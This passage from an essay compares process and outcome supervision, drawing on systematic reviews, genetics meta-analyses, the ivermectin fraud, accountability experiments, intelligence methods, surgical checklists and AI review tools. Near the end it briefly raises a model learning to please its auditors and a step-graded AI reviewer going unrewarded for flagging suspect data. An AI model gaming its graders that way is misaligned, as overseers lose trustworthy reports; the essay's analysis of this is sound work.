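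The system would also have to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Ought's sketch of a review of iron supplements treats a meta-analysis as one of the studies to find and combine. A review of statins done this way could find 21 favourable meta-analyses and report overwhelming support, when the evidence was one set of small trials. Flawed papers can also outnumber good ones. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used the American survey to link low vitamin D to depression, but a more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total and the thorough one had two, so a system that weighed evidence by the number of papers or citations would favour the weaker analyses.

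Slant is harder to prevent because a fast system helps both honest and dishonest users. An AI system could run every defensible version of a review, far more than a human team would attempt, and report how many find a benefit. But a sponsor could run the same versions in private and publish only the most flattering one, with a complete and accurate record of its steps. To catch this, a supervisor would need a log of every version run, kept by someone other than the sponsor.

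## Can a review follow every rule and still be wrong?

Even a careful team with no sponsor and a worthwhile question can reach a false conclusion if the studies it pools share a fault that its rules don't detect. The best-documented example comes from genetics.

Until about 2005, most researchers looking for the genetic causes of a disease studied candidate genes. They picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant and checked whether one version of it was more common in people with the disease. When studies disagreed, other researchers pooled them in meta-analyses. In 2016, John Ioannidis estimated that these made up 13% of all meta-analyses. He described them as well reported and carefully tabulated, and told Quartz that at face value they "seem to be very well done".

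Large consortia then began running genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome instead of a few chosen in advance. According to Ioannidis, almost 99% of candidate-gene associations failed this test.

Research on depression followed this pattern. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, which describes the field as of 2013, lists 26 genes that researchers had studied by meta-analysis. Seven had a statistically significant link to depression. If none of the genes mattered, chance would have produced only one or two, or slightly more because researchers analysed some genes several times. The largest meta-analysis of one much-studied variant, in a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin, pooled 39 studies of 6,836 people with depression and 14,903 without. It found an odds ratio of 1.09 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.16). *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3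 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that Border and colleagues later tested 18 of the most popular depression genes in much larger samples and found little evidence that any of them mattered.

### What an inspector would have seen

*The Geometric Increase in Meta-Analyses from China in the Genomic Era* (Ioannidis, Chang and colleagues, 2013) compared 50 genetic meta-analyses from China, by then the largest producer, with 50 from the United States. Of the Chinese ones, 88% dealt with candidate genes and 80% concluded that an association existed, but only one reported a result that met the standard for genome-wide studies, a p-value below 0.00000005. That standard is the usual 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in a scan of the genome. Candidate-gene researchers had collectively run many tests too, but each team judged its own result as if it were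 the only one.

American researchers made the same mistake when they pooled the same kind of study. They concluded that there was an association in eight of 16 meta-analyses of genes that genome-wide studies had not confirmed.

The Chinese teams were more careful in one respect. Among the meta-analyses based on a literature search, 21 of 48 from China covered Chinese-language databases, compared with one of 12 from the United States. Cochrane's rules call for this thoroughness, but here it may have made the results worse. In *Local Literature Bias in Genetic Epidemiology*, Pan and colleagues (2005) had found that wherever a gene had a sizeable Chinese literature, the Chinese studies showed a larger effect than studies from elsewhere. In five of six such topics, the difference was too large to be explained by chance. The Chinese studies' reported methods were no worse than the others', so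 Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that researchers were selectively reporting positive results. If so, a reviewer who appraised each study's methods would have had no reason to exclude the Chinese studies.

Ioannidis and colleagues did not assess the quality of the 100 meta-analyses in depth, and some of the teams probably broke rules. But a flawless repeat of each meta-analysis would have pooled the same studies and reached much the same answer. An inspector using today's rules would object to the lenient threshold, but the strict one became standard only with the genome-wide studies. Geneticists learned that the conclusions were false by testing them on new data, not by inspecting how reviewers had reached them.

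### Why pooling can't remove a shared bias

Each study's estimate is the sum of the true effect, any bias, and random error. When reviewers average many studies, the random errors tend to cancel out because they differ from study to study, but a bias that pushes every study in the same direction remains.

Suppose a gene has no effect on a disease, so the true log odds ratio is 0. Every study's estimate is biased upward by 0.10, perhaps because researchers tend to report whichever analysis looks best, and has a standard error of 0.20. If a review pools k of these studies with equal weight, the pooled estimate will be around 0.10 however large k is, but its standard error will be 0.20 ÷ √k. The z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, will be around 0.5 × √k. A result is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

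| Studies | Pooled standard error | Typical estimate (95% interval) | Typical z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 (−0.29 to 0.49) | 0.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) | 1.0 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 2.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 5.0 | over 99% |

Because of the bias, adding studies makes reviewers more confident in a false result. With about 16 or more studies, the typical interval no longer includes the true value. Without the bias, the last column would be 5% in every row.

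The meta-analysis of the serotonin gene looks much like the third row. Its odds ratio of 1.09 is a log odds ratio of 0.09, and its z-score is about 2.6. A small bias would have been enough to produce this result, though the similarity doesn't prove that one did.

The usual safeguards don't help much here. The 25 studies would vary no more than expected by chance, so a random-effects model would give almost the same answer as a fixed-effect one. Leaving out any one study would change little. Someone grading the certainty of the evidence would see consistent results and a narrow interval, and would have no reason to mark it down on either count. A second team would probably get the same result, but the REPRISE researchers, who repeated published reviews, warn that a replicable finding can still be invalid.

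Reviewers can lower the grade if they can see what causes the bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting. Otherwise they need a study that doesn't share the bias. Even then, they should compare it with the others before pooling it. Suppose one unbiased study is as precise as all 25 biased ones together and finds an effect of 0. Pooling everything would give 0.05, halfway between the true effect and the biased estimate. If reviewers compared the results first, they would see that something was wrong.

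### How meta-analyses compare with large trials

Several researchers have compared medical meta-analyses with later large trials. *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier et al., 1997) covered 12 trials, each with at least 1,000 patients, that four leading journals published between 1991 and 1994. It matched them with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions, which gave 40 outcomes to compare. A result counted as positive if the treatment was significantly better and negative otherwise. The large trial was negative for 32% of the outcomes where the meta-analysis was positive, and positive for 33% of those where the meta-analysis was negative.

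Most of the disagreement comes from sorting results by significance, so it doesn't show that meta-analyses mislead doctors a third of the time. In 32 of the 40 comparisons, both estimates pointed in the same direction. The two were never significant in opposite directions, and they differed significantly in only five cases (12%), compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Some of the failures were still serious. A meta-analysis of 394 patients found that low-dose aspirin in pregnancy prevented poor fetal growth, but a trial of 9,364 patients did not confirm this. A shared bias towards positive results could explain that case, but not most of the others, because in 54% of the disagreements the meta-analysis found no significant effect and the large trial then found one. This happened, for example, with the effect of eating less salt on diastolic blood pressure.

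Cappelleri and colleagues (1996), in *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, used a different test and got a more favourable result. They looked only at each meta-analysis's main outcome and checked whether large and small trials differed by more than the variation among trials would explain. Large and small trials agreed in 90% of 79 meta-analyses when "large" meant at least 1,000 patients, and in 82% of 61 when it depended on statistical power. The researchers found plausible reasons for 10 of the 15 disagreements; nine involved differences in patients' underlying risk or in trial design, and one suggested publication bias. The choice of outcomes may explain part of the contrast with LeLorier's figures, since *Comparison of Large Versus Smaller Randomized Trials for Mental Health-Related Interventions* cites a comparison of these studies that found disagreement may be less common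 for primary outcomes.

All of this assumes that the large trial is correct. Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000), in *Discrepancies among megatrials*, tested that assumption by comparing large trials with one another. They found 289 pairs of trials of the same treatment, measuring the same outcome in the same kind of patient. In 27% of the pairs, the two results differed significantly. Agreement between the trials' conclusions, measured by kappa, was 0.40, close to the 0.35 that LeLorier and colleagues had found between meta-analyses and large trials. So a doctor who relied on one large trial instead of the meta-analysis would not necessarily get a more dependable answer.

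The comparisons also provide little evidence about the protocol itself. LeLorier and colleagues used whatever meta-analyses existed, all from before 1995, without checking how closely they had followed any rules. Stricter reviews might have done better.

### How meta-analyses compare with replications in psychology

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems with a multi-laboratory replication, in which many teams run the same experiment according to a plan they registered in advance. The teams report the combined result whatever it is, which leaves little room for selective publication.

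In *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) matched 17 pre-registered, multiple-lab replication projects with meta-analyses on the same topics, which together covered more than 370,000 participants. The two effect sizes differed significantly in 12 of the 17 pairs, and the meta-analytic effect was on average about three times as large as the replication effect. The version published in 2020 used 15 pairs and also found a roughly threefold difference.

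Kvarven and colleagues blamed publication bias and questionable research practices, such as choosing an analysis after seeing the data. They tried several statistical corrections for publication bias, found that the estimates were still too large, and concluded that the corrections don't work well enough.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, replied that this reasoning is circular, because the corrections look inadequate only if publication bias caused the whole gap. They therefore tried the most extreme correction they could, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and pooling the rest. For the 13 meta-analyses where this was possible and the original estimate exceeded the replication, the average effect fell from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.17. In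 62% of them, the corrected estimate was still larger than the replication's.

One of the 15 topics was whether imagining a conversation with someone from another social group makes people more willing to meet members of that group. In the original studies, researchers chose groups that suited their own countries. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites asked people to imagine talking with a Muslim, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. The replication may have found a smaller effect because this choice made it a worse test in some places.

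This is a fair warning against treating replications as the truth, but the extreme correction is not quite a worst case, because it assumes that the non-significant results are unselected. If researchers tried several analyses and reported the most impressive one even when it wasn't significant, those results would be inflated too, and so would the corrected estimate.

Lewis and colleagues also found that the meta-analyses helped show which effects were larger. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the replications, though with only 15 pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.90. A psychologist could reasonably use a meta-analysis to decide which effects to study further, but should expect the effects to be smaller than it suggests. Psychologists may prefer to replicate findings that people already doubt, in which case a typical meta-analysis would be less inflated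 than these.

### Pooling trials that can't be trusted

Reviewers can also follow their rules and still pool fabricated results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reviewed trials of ivermectin, a drug used to treat parasites. Bryant and colleagues pooled 15 trials in 2021 and found that ivermectin reduced the risk of death by 62% (risk ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.73). They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Hill and colleagues also reported a large improvement in survival.

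Both teams had included an Egyptian trial that existed only as a preprint. Jack Lawrence, then a medical student in London, read it and found copied text. Lawrence and several data analysts then examined the trial's patient records, which contained apparent duplicates and people who seemed to have died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021. Hill and colleagues retracted their article, repeated the analysis, and found that the survival benefit depended on trials that were potentially fraudulent or at high risk of bias. In 2022, a trial of 1,358 outpatients in Brazil found no significant reduction in the need for hospital care.

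Cochrane's risk-of-bias questions were not designed to detect made-up trials. Reviewers answer them mostly from what the trialists report, and someone who invents a trial can report perfect randomisation.

Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of retracted trials on reviews and guidelines in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (the VITALITY study). They took 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted for any reason, found reviews that had pooled them, and recalculated the results without them. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, this changed the statistical significance of 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Affected reviews were cited in 157 clinical guidelines.

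These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. Some results would also change in significance if reviewers removed sound trials, as the invented iron trials showed. But the study can count only the bad trials that somebody has caught, and the commentary describes retractions as a small part of a much larger problem.

Reviewers usually couldn't have avoided the problem by checking for retractions. A 2025 study by Possamai and colleagues, summarised in Primary Care Notebook, found that most retractions came after the review was published. A team could have checked every trial, found no retraction notice, and still published a result that depended on false data.

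Review organisations have responded by adding checks on whether a trial is trustworthy at all. Cochrane introduced a policy on "problematic studies" in 2021. When its reviewers updated their ivermectin review the following year, they accepted only trials registered before the trial began. They dropped seven of the 14 trials in the earlier version, six because of this rule and one because it was not randomised. Researchers have also developed INSPECT-SR, a tool for checking each trial in a review, including whether its results are plausible and whether anyone has raised concerns about it.

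The new checks have drawbacks. An honest team may fail to register its trial in time, and registration doesn't prove that a trial was carried out. Reviewers must also judge whether results are too neat to be real, so two review teams may exclude different trials.

### How do people find out that a rule is missing?

The protocol for systematic reviews has improved because people keep adding rules after something goes wrong. A reviewer who applies the current checks to the ivermectin trials is much less likely to be fooled than one working in early 2021. An AI system trained to follow the protocol could likewise benefit from many of the lessons of the profession's past mistakes at once.

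But somebody has to discover each mistake first, and checking whether reviewers followed the existing rules would not have revealed these. Geneticists learned of theirs from studies large enough to test the earlier claims. Lawrence inspected the process behind the Egyptian trial, but went well beyond the protocol's requirements by examining the patient records. Process supervision can therefore catch such errors if the supervisor examines the raw material. The supervisor also needs a reason to look, and ivermectin attracted far more attention than most drugs.

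Finding out that a conclusion is wrong doesn't always show which rule to change. Kvarven and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues compared the same 15 pairs of results in psychology, but their explanations call for different rules. If Kvarven and colleagues are right, reviewers need better corrections for publication bias. If Lewis and colleagues are right, reviewers should pay more attention to how well each experiment suited its participants, and the people running replications may need to change their methods too.

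Ought wanted process supervision for long-range forecasts, which offer few chances to discover mistakes. An error like the one in candidate-gene research could remain in a forecasting protocol for a long time unless people can test the protocol on older questions whose answers they now know.

Training a system only to follow the protocol could even make such errors harder to find. Suppose an AI reviewer in early 2021 had noticed that two groups of patients in an ivermectin trial had suspiciously similar records. The protocol had no step for checking this, so a supervisor who graded only the prescribed steps would have given the reviewer no credit for raising the problem, and might have marked it down for leaving out an eligible trial.

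## Do people reach better conclusions when they are judged on procedure?

Studies of published reviews can't easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having a careful team. Psychologists can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of supervision. People under process accountability expect to explain how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability expect to answer for how it turned out.

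### Explaining yourself to a stranger

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, though its benefits could be modest. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability did not make these judgements more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that people who said they were 70% sure were right closer to 70% of the time. In another it made them better at giving higher probabilities to correct answers. But they also used irrelevant information more often.

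*Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, examines when accountability reduces errors, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Sluga's doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, summarises the theory behind this work. According to the theory, people who know what their audience thinks tend to drift towards that view, while people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Accountability helps most when people learn about it before they see the evidence and can't guess what the audience wants to hear, because they then look for flaws in their own reasoning. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that people must also respect the audience.

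A codified protocol does not meet these conditions very well, because people who follow it know in advance what the audience wants. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in most laboratory experiments, researchers told participants they would have to justify their method, but not which methods the evaluators considered good. They suggest that in organisations with well-known standards, the same pressure could simply make people conform, even to a defective practice. The early experiments therefore support asking people to explain their reasoning much more than they support grading people against a fixed list of steps.

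Patil and colleagues also suspect that the comparison was unfair. Participants judged on process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel the researchers valued their views. Those judged on outcomes often received only a score or a bonus.

### Which tasks benefit?

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage of being judged on procedure depends on the task. De Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*, gives the fullest account of the three experiments. In the first, 131 students predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. The students made 120 predictions and learned the correct score after each one. Half expected to be interviewed about their strategy, and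 the others expected to be evaluated on their accuracy.

For some students, each feature (C₁, C₂ and C₃, each 0 or 1) added a fixed amount to the phone's popularity, apart from some random noise:

popularity = 1 + 3C₁ + 2C₂ + C₃

For the others, the researchers put this score, P, through a second formula, 7 − ⅔(P − 4)², so that the effect of each feature depended on which other features the phone had. Adding the second feature to a phone with no features raised its popularity from 1.0 to 6.3, but adding it to a phone that already had the first lowered it from 7.0 to 4.3.

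Process accountability made predictions more accurate when the features added up, but made no significant difference when they interacted. A second experiment with 87 students showed the same pattern. In the additive task, the typical error on a ten-point scale was 2.46 under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. In a third experiment, with 86 students and only an additive task, the errors were 1.38 and 1.71. The students who benefited were mainly those who scored lower on a reasoning test or were less in the habit of thinking analytically. De Langhe concludes that having to justify a method encourages people to work out a rule for each feature, which helps only if such rules fit the task.

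Later tests found weaker effects or none. Sluga repeated the phone task, with advice from de Langhe, and found effects about half as large, with much weaker evidence that they were real. Hoffmann and colleagues asked people to estimate how poisonous various cartoon bugs were. In 20 of 250 practice trials, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. This did not improve accuracy among the 144 people whose task involved interacting features or the 110 whose task involved features with effects that simply added up. It only made people less confident immediately afterwards.

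Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who explained their judgements with people who didn't, whereas de Langhe's comparison group was held accountable for their results. The advantage in de Langhe's earlier study may therefore have appeared because worrying about results made the comparison group worse. However, everyone in the bug experiments earned money for accuracy, so nobody was completely free of accountability for their results.

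The quality of participants' reasons for their estimates had little correlation with their accuracy (−0.03 in one experiment and 0.16 in the other). A supervisor who read only the explanations would therefore have had little basis for deciding whose estimates to trust.

### Ten months of forecasting

Laboratory tasks usually take about an hour, and the experimenter knows the correct method. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied a longer and messier task in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts at any time.

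Everyone in the main comparison received 90 minutes of training in forecasting guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened before and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on process, accuracy or an equal mix of both.

The process score was about as carefully designed as any used in process supervision of people. Half of it came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the guidelines.

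The accuracy score, called a Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
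| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The people judged on process made the worst forecasts but wrote the most persuasive comments. When readers changed their forecasts, comments from all three groups improved accuracy by about the same amount, so the process group helped its readers more often.

The differences were smaller between individuals than between group averages. A typical person in the process group scored only about 0.02 worse than one in the accuracy group, and people judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. The gap between the process and accuracy groups was wider for later questions in the tournament. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on accuracy felt freer to experiment and gradually learned things that the guidelines didn't cover.

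In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Good forecasters may use the guidelines when they fit the question, while people who want a high process score have a reason to use them even when they don't. Untrained people judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.269, so the training made no clear difference in this tournament, although it had improved accuracy in earlier years.

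Faster feedback may explain part of the gap, because people judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month, while those judged on process received theirs monthly. Chang and colleagues also accept that better guidelines or more detailed comments might have helped the process group. And the tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well, because it had more than 130 clear questions that were settled within months. It shows that a process score built from three years of evidence can still be a worse target than the results, but not that Ought was wrong to recommend process supervision for forecasts over decades, for which nobody can supply accuracy scores so quickly.

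### Sticking to the rules, or straying from them

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found that process accountability made people stick to rules too closely in a prediction task, while outcome accountability made them depart from the rules too readily.

People can become less accurate by departing from a good rule or by keeping to one that has stopped working. Suppose a rule for choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, and nobody can tell in advance when it will fail. Someone who always follows it will be right 70% of the time. Someone who tries to do better by departing from it in a random 30% of cases will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. But if circumstances change and the rule becomes right only 40% of the time, someone who keeps following it will do worse than chance, while someone who notices and does the opposite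 will be right 60% of the time.

People judged on results are therefore more likely to notice that a rule has stopped working, but also more likely to abandon one that works. Patil and colleagues found that group norms could reduce both errors, keeping a bad rule and abandoning a good one. They also found that which kind of accountability works better depends on how good the rules are and how much of the outcome is chance.

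### Analysing competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a protocol of their own for reaching conclusions. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting evidence for it. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence and arguments.
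3. Draw a grid with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is, trying to disprove it rather than prove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the favourite.
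8. Name future events that would show the conclusion needs to change.

Each step seems sensible, and a supervisor could inspect the grid. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work as they liked on a problem where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The evidence that the method reduced bias towards a favourite hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith found that the method did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed this bias.

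Analysts skipped some of the method's steps even though they had just been trained in it and knew that researchers were studying them. The method's defenders can blame poor adherence, as defenders of systematic reviews do, but busy analysts in an ordinary office will probably skip steps too.

The grid can also mislead someone who fills it in correctly. Suppose two items of evidence count against hypothesis A, each twice as likely if B is true, and one item counts against B, being ten times as likely if A is true. An analyst who prefers the hypothesis with the fewest items against it will choose B. If the items are independent and the hypotheses were initially equally likely, the odds favour A by 10 to 4. Heuer warned analysts not to let the grid decide for them, but an analyst who heeds that warning is again relying on the judgement that the method was supposed to discipline.

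In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used Heuer's method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers then reduced the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and averaging them across analysts.

### The surgical checklist

The most famous success is in surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, some of which the team goes through before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check that the patient has received any antibiotics needed.

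Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then told its hospitals to use such checklists and to report publicly how often they did. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared over 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number after it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 0.80 to 1.03 times the earlier odds.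 This is consistent with a useful reduction in deaths, but not with the near-halving seen in the first study.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it. A nurse can tick every box in a few seconds while the surgeon is doing something else.

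A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012) gives this some support. After one hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 0.44 times what they had been before for patients whose checklist was complete, but about the same as before for patients whose checklist was partly complete or missing. Staff are less likely to finish a checklist in an emergency, though, when the patient is also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but may not have fully removed this bias.

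Compliance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed to its results, and its patients were at higher risk than Ontario's. Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing much of what the checklist required. But in 2015 Haugen and colleagues reported a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where departments introduced the checklist in random order and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. They also trained the staff. The checklist can evidently help, but requiring staff to use it and recording that they ticked the boxes may not be enough.

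### What makes a protocol useful?

Many of the surgical items are actions that others in the room can see, and some were supported by evidence before they were put on a checklist. Researchers had already shown that giving antibiotics shortly before surgery prevents infections, and the drugs work even if the team doubts the value of checklists. It is much harder to observe whether an analyst has followed Heuer's instruction to try to disprove each hypothesis, and intelligence agencies adopted his method without first testing whether that step, or any other, improved conclusions.

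Fast feedback also helps, because people can find out when a step isn't working. Permission to depart from the steps for a stated reason helps too. The forecasters judged on accuracy had the same guidelines as the others but could ignore them when they didn't fit. Permission alone might encourage the reckless departures that Patil and colleagues found, so people also need to learn whether their exceptions turned out well. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so it's hard to know which matters most.

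Some of these findings depend on human motives and may not apply to AI. A language model has no career to protect and doesn't get bored partway through a long checklist. There is also little reason to expect it to resent an inspection or work harder for an audience it respects. So even if process accountability makes people think more carefully, developers shouldn't expect it to do the same for a model.

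The findings about tasks apply better to AI. A rule that treats features separately will fail when they interact, whether a person or a model applies it. A system graded only on its steps gets no information about whether the steps work, just as the forecasters couldn't learn from their process scores how accurate they were. The findings about conformity may also apply, since a model can learn to please its auditors, as Byrnes warned, without wanting approval the way people do.

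## What happens when an AI carries out the protocol?

AI systems can now carry out most of the steps of a systematic review, and researchers have compared several of them with human reviewers.

### The stages of an automated review

An automated review follows much the same order as a human one:

1. Someone writes the question and the eligibility criteria, which become part of the model's instructions.
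2. A person or the system searches the databases, and software removes duplicate records.
3. A language model reads each title and abstract and decides whether to keep the record. It then reads the full text of whatever it kept and decides again.
4. A model extracts each study's methods and results, ideally with the passage that each figure came from.
5. A model answers the risk-of-bias questions for each study.
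6. Statistical software pools the results, and a person or a model writes the report.

A team led by Christian Cao built one such system, otto-SR. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a user first uploads the records from a search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then converts the articles into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models are now well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

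Researchers usually judge screening by two measures:

sensitivity = eligible studies kept ÷ all eligible studies

specificity = ineligible records rejected ÷ all ineligible records

A system that keeps every paper has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Sensitivity matters more in the early stages, because a later step can discard an irrelevant paper but can't recover a missing one.

### Two days for twelve reviews

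Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers working in pairs:

| Step | Material | otto-SR | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

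Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about two eligible records and keep about 104 ineligible ones. A pair of human reviewers would miss about nine and keep about 94.

However, Cao and colleagues counted a study as eligible if the original review had included it. The 81.7% therefore measures how often a new pair of people agreed with the original team. Some disagreements may have been mistakes, but others could have come from rules the original team never wrote down, as happened in REPRISE.

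The team then ran otto-SR on all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, starting from 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer, because the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. But according to the project's web page, the original reviewers had probably missed a median of two studies per review. With the new data, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

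All this took two days, but two human reviewers examined every discrepancy, and the team ran the new meta-analyses on data that two people had verified. The three changed results therefore came from otto-SR and its checkers together, and we don't know how many of the 12 would have been wrong without the checking. The web page nevertheless claims that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". Cao used the word "superhuman" again in a conference abstract in May 2026, although the revised paper claims only "high performance".

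Justin Clark of Bond University was excited by the first version of the paper until he read it closely. He told *Nature* that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review", and the tasks he listed as missing included designing the review, searching for studies, judging bias and analysing the data (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). The revised paper adds a risk-of-bias assessment, but users still have to supply the search results. Outsiders also can't easily test the system, which was unreleased as of 2026 according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. The librarian who compiled the page could not assess it without access.

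### Elicit's claims for its own product

Elicit began as a project at Ought, the organisation behind the argument for process supervision, and is now a company that sells a research assistant. It has launched a version of its systematic review product for PRISMA 2020, the reporting checklist. Elicit gives these figures for it:

| Step | The company's own figure |
|---|---|
| Search by meaning instead of keywords | finds 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews |
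| Screening abstracts | 97% sensitivity, 93% specificity |
| Screening full texts | 99.5% sensitivity, 70% specificity |
| Extracting methods, participants and interventions | 96% accuracy |

Elicit reports 98% sensitivity for pairs of human reviewers screening abstracts, far above the 81.7% in the otto-SR study, although the two tests used different reviews and different stages of screening. Whether a tool beats "human performance" evidently depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with.

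Small losses also add up. If reviewers searched by meaning alone and the misses at each stage were independent, about 92% of eligible studies would reach the review, based on Elicit's figures (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.995). The company recommends adding keyword searches, which should raise this figure. It also acknowledges that searching by meaning is less transparent and harder to reproduce.

Elicit argues that general chatbots are unsuitable for systematic reviews because they don't follow a standard process with a reproducible search, documented exclusions and traceable data. It describes PRISMA as "a property of the process that produced it", which nobody can add to a finished output, and says it built its product because it believes in process supervision. The product records a reason and a supporting quotation for every screening decision, links every extracted value to its source, and draws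 the PRISMA flow diagram automatically.

This is partly right, because software that keeps records as it works saves reviewers from reconstructing their exclusions later. But a search can be fully logged and still be poor. Elicit also writes, incorrectly, that PRISMA "expects dual review for every paper". Under PRISMA, reviewers should report how many people screened each record, and the rule about two people comes from Cochrane.

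### Independent tests of Elicit

The searches have done much worse in outside tests. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* used four completed reviews as case studies. In the worst case, Elicit found only 25.5% of the eligible studies, and screening could not recover the rest even if it worked as well as the company claims. But a high proportion of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, including some that the original searches had missed, so the evaluators recommended it as a supplement to traditional searching.

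The gap between 25.5% and 95% may be due partly to improvements in the product since that test and partly to how many results the evaluators counted. On a benchmark of biomedical questions, Elicit reports that its first 50 results included an average of 60.3% of the papers experts had used, compared with 47.4% for the next-best system. A reviewer who stopped there would still miss many papers. Guidance from February 2026, reproduced by Cochrane, accepts tools such as Elicit for exploring a literature but advises against using them for the formal search.

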